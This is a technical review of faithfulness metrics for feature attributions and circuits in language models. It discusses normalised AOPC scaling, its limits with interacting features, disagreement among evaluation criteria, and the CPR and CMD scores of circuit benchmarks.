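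### Scaling between the worst and best orderings

Edin and colleagues instead look for the orderings of the features that give the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each model and input. They then apply min-max scaling:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

(This follows the algorithm in their paper. The equation printed there subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give a perfect ranking a score of 0.)

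The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for $f_1$, and 0.35 and 0.90 for $f_2$. A perfect ranking reaches the upper limit for each model, so both now score 1. The table also includes the case where a method swaps the two strongest features of each model.

| Ranking | Raw or divided by the null difference | Scaled between the limits |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, perfect | 0.75 | 1 |
| $f_2$, perfect | 0.90 | 1 |
| $f_1$, top two swapped | 0.725 | 0.90 |
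| $f_2$, top two swapped | 0.775 | 0.77 |

Scaling also reverses the order of the two flawed rankings. The new order is more sensible, since confusing weights of 0.4 and 0.3 is a smaller mistake than confusing weights of 0.7 and 0.2.

Finding the limits takes the most computation. Twelve features have about 479 million orderings. Because the output depends only on which features are missing, it is enough to evaluate the 4,096 possible subsets, but even this is infeasible for a text of 100 words. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds an ordering one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising partial orderings at each step. They run it once for each limit.

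### How much normalising changed the results

Their experiments covered twelve language models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each was trained on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 (sentiment), AG-News (news topics) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). They graded eight attribution methods.

On 339 Yelp reviews short enough for exhaustive search, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

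For longer texts, Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalising. The table gives Kendall correlations, which are 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
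| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of models generally changed more than the rankings of attribution methods. The paper calls this pattern consistent across all datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. The model rankings are also short, so swapping a single pair can change a correlation a lot.

The pattern follows mostly from the arithmetic of normalising. For one model and one input, normalising subtracts the same number from every method's grade and divides by the same range, so it can't change the methods' order. Their order can change only when researchers average over many inputs, because inputs with a narrow range then count for more. Two models have different limits even on the same input, so normalising can change the models' order without any averaging.

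Normalising also mattered more for short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that models use only a few words of a long text, so deleting most of the words changes nothing. If one model relies equally on three words and another on six, and the words are ranked perfectly, their comprehensiveness is 0.90 and 0.75 for a 10-word text, but 0.99 and 0.975 for a 100-word text. The first model's unfair advantage shrinks from 0.15 to 0.015.

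Large differences remained after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data.

For a text of $N$ words and a beam of size $B$, beam search needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model, whereas the raw AOPC needs $N$. With a beam of 5, a text of 100 words takes around 50,000 runs instead of 100. Those 50,000 runs took about a minute for a BERT model with 110 million parameters on one A100 graphics card, and texts at BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. AG-News needed a beam of 1,000 before the AOPC limits stabilised. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can reuse them across methods.

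Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores between models, and the practice continues. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and concluded that explanations often became less faithful, even when accuracy held up. The paper's formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unnormalised, although two of the researchers had worked on the normalised version.

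Their conclusion may still be right, but the raw scores are not enough evidence for it. Suppose removing layers lowers a model's confidence from 90% to 60%, while its confidence on an empty input stays at 50%. Deleting the whole text then lowers its confidence by 10 points instead of 40, so comprehensiveness would fall even if the attributions ranked the words as well as before.

### What scaling doesn't fix

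Beam search can miss the best and worst orderings, so any error makes the upper limit too low or the lower limit too high, and the range too narrow. If the true limits are 0.2 and 0.8 but the search finds 0.3 and 0.7, a raw score of 0.6 is normalized to 0.75 instead of 0.67. The error can also differ between models, which can distort comparisons between them. Edin and colleagues double the beam size until the limits stop changing, but stable limits aren't necessarily correct.

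Deleting words also produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so a fall in the output may be partly due to the unfamiliar input. The researchers replaced words with a mask token in every model except GPT-2, which has no mask token, and used the end-of-sequence token there. A comparison between GPT-2 and BERT therefore also compares two kinds of deletion. Normalising may make this worse, since the upper limit is found by searching for the deletions that disrupt the model's output most.

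Some differences between models may also be worth keeping. A user who sees only the top feature learns about 70% of the output of $f_2$ but 40% of the output of $f_1$, and scaling hides this advantage of $f_2$. Edin and colleagues agree that relying on few features may be desirable but want to measure it separately, using entropy, which is higher when the contributions are more evenly spread. For these weights, it is 1.85 bits for $f_1$ and 1.16 bits for $f_2$. This seems right to me as long as researchers report both the scaled score and the entropy.

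Interactions between features cause a deeper problem. Edin and colleagues give two more toy models with the same four features:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4) \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$$

They use these to show that interactions change the limits. We can also calculate the scaled scores for a random ranking, averaged over all possible orders, and for a ranking by exact Shapley values, which are 0.35 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.15 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ in both models.

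| Model | Limits | Random ranking, scaled | Shapley ranking, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_3$ ("or") | 0.325 to 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| $f_4$ ("and") | 0.65 to 0.925 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

A scaled score of 0.5 is thus better than chance for $f_3$ and worse for $f_4$. For the linear models, chance is exactly 0.5. The Shapley values are equally correct for both $f_3$ and $f_4$, yet they score 1.00 on $f_3$ and barely beat random rankings on $f_4$. To get the top score on $f_4$, a method would have to rank one feature from each pair first, which has little to do with how much each feature contributes.

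A gap such as that between 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa might mean that the method ranks RoBERTa's features badly, or that RoBERTa's features interact in ways that no simple ranking captures. Edin and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind but haven't tested it. Publishing the score of random rankings for each model would at least show any differences in chance level between the models.

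### Criteria that disagree about one model

Even for a single model, which explanation counts as faithful can depend on the measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They grade three explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using each explanation's top two features, and by infidelity, which here is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the real effect of removing that feature.

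| Attribution scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The scores in the top row match the effect of removing each feature on its own. But removing the last two features together lowers the output by 19, while removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1, so the explanation that ranks them first scores higher on comprehensiveness.

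Normalising can't settle such disagreements, because it doesn't change how explanations rank for a given model and input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't settle them either. They reconstruct eight measures, including AOPC, in a common form and find that they test different claims. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate but doesn't specify which claim to make, so people have to justify their choice of measure by how they will use the explanation.

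Their example is the notice of the principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the logit for default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting an error in the applicant's credit use would lower the logit by 4, more than removing either of the stated factors.

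Whether a lender's refusal notice is faithful depends on whether it should divide responsibility for the refusal or tell the applicant what to fix. An auditor comparing two lenders' notices would have to decide this first and apply the same measure to both. The paper doesn't address comparisons between models, but its argument implies that a shared scale is useful only once people agree on what an attribution should claim.

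### The same ratio for circuits

Researchers who study the inside of language models use a similar ratio to grade circuits, the parts of a network that they believe produce a behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such work, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt. Every part outside the circuit takes the value it would have for the altered prompt. In the empty circuit, $\varnothing$, this applies to every part. The empty circuit therefore scores 0 and the full network scores 1.

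This has the same form and the same weakness as the normalised sufficiency of Carton and colleagues. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ were networks whose parts had those weights, the best single-part circuit would score 0.4 in one and 0.7 in the other.

Mueller and colleagues measure the ratio for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

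- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

They recommend CPR to people looking for parts that help the model do a task, and CMD to people who want to explain everything the model does, including parts that hurt its performance. They don't scale the scores between the best and worst possible values, because those are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. Searching for them, as Edin and colleagues do for words, would be far too slow, because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections at this level of detail and a beam search of size 5 would take about five billion runs.

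### Scores above 1

The ratio has no upper bound. Some parts of a network push its output away from the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises CPR. A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would get a CPR of 1, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports values as high as 3.20.

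The score of 3.20 comes from a leading method applied to Gemma 2, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model. The two scores must describe different circuits, because if a curve averages 3.20, its average distance from 1, and so its CMD, is at least 2.20.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. For CMD, researchers choose parts by the absolute size of their attribution scores, which brings in parts that work against the answer. For CPR, they keep the signs. The paper's method has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task, but the two are about level on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that their method may be better at distinguishing helpful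 parts from harmful ones. That is useful, but they call the method "more faithful" based on CPR, and a circuit that overshoots is a worse copy of the model.

Overshoot also makes CPR a poor way to compare models. On the name task, the leading method's CPR is 1.63 for Qwen 2.5 and 3.20 for Gemma 2. The difference may only mean that Gemma has stronger parts working against the right answer. In the shared task, Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the methods, because the best one seemed to depend on which score was used.

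The ratio is especially unstable for a single prompt. Wu and Barez (2026) found this in *Query Circuits* with multiple-choice questions about marketing, where they measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Full model | Full model, altered question | Circuit | Ratio | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
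| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model did better on the altered question than on the original, so the denominator is negative. The circuit did worse than the model did on either version and still got a ratio above 1.

The last column shows their replacement score. It divides the gap between circuit and model by the gap between the model's results on the two versions of the question, then subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of 0. This treats overshoot and undershoot alike, but a small denominator still magnifies errors. On question 1, the circuit differs from the model by only 0.14 but scores 0, because the model's two results differ by 0.12. The same error on question 3 would have given a score of about 0.67.

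Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to both CPR and CMD in *Slaying the Hydra*. Half of each score comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, although the point is to find a small circuit. On a subject-verb agreement task with a Qwen model, both scores were better for a set of circuits that recovered the behaviour only at larger sizes and then overshot than for a set that recovered it at smaller sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring size on a logarithmic scale. If the scale ran from 0.1% to 100%, circuits with up to 10% of the connections would count for two-thirds of the score instead of about a tenth.

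They also measure how much of the behaviour disappears when they disable the circuit, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. The ratio only measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the network is disabled, so it can't be used to answer either question. In GPT-2, for example, some backup parts start supplying the right name only after researchers disable the parts that normally do so. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour well even if the model could produce it without that circuit.
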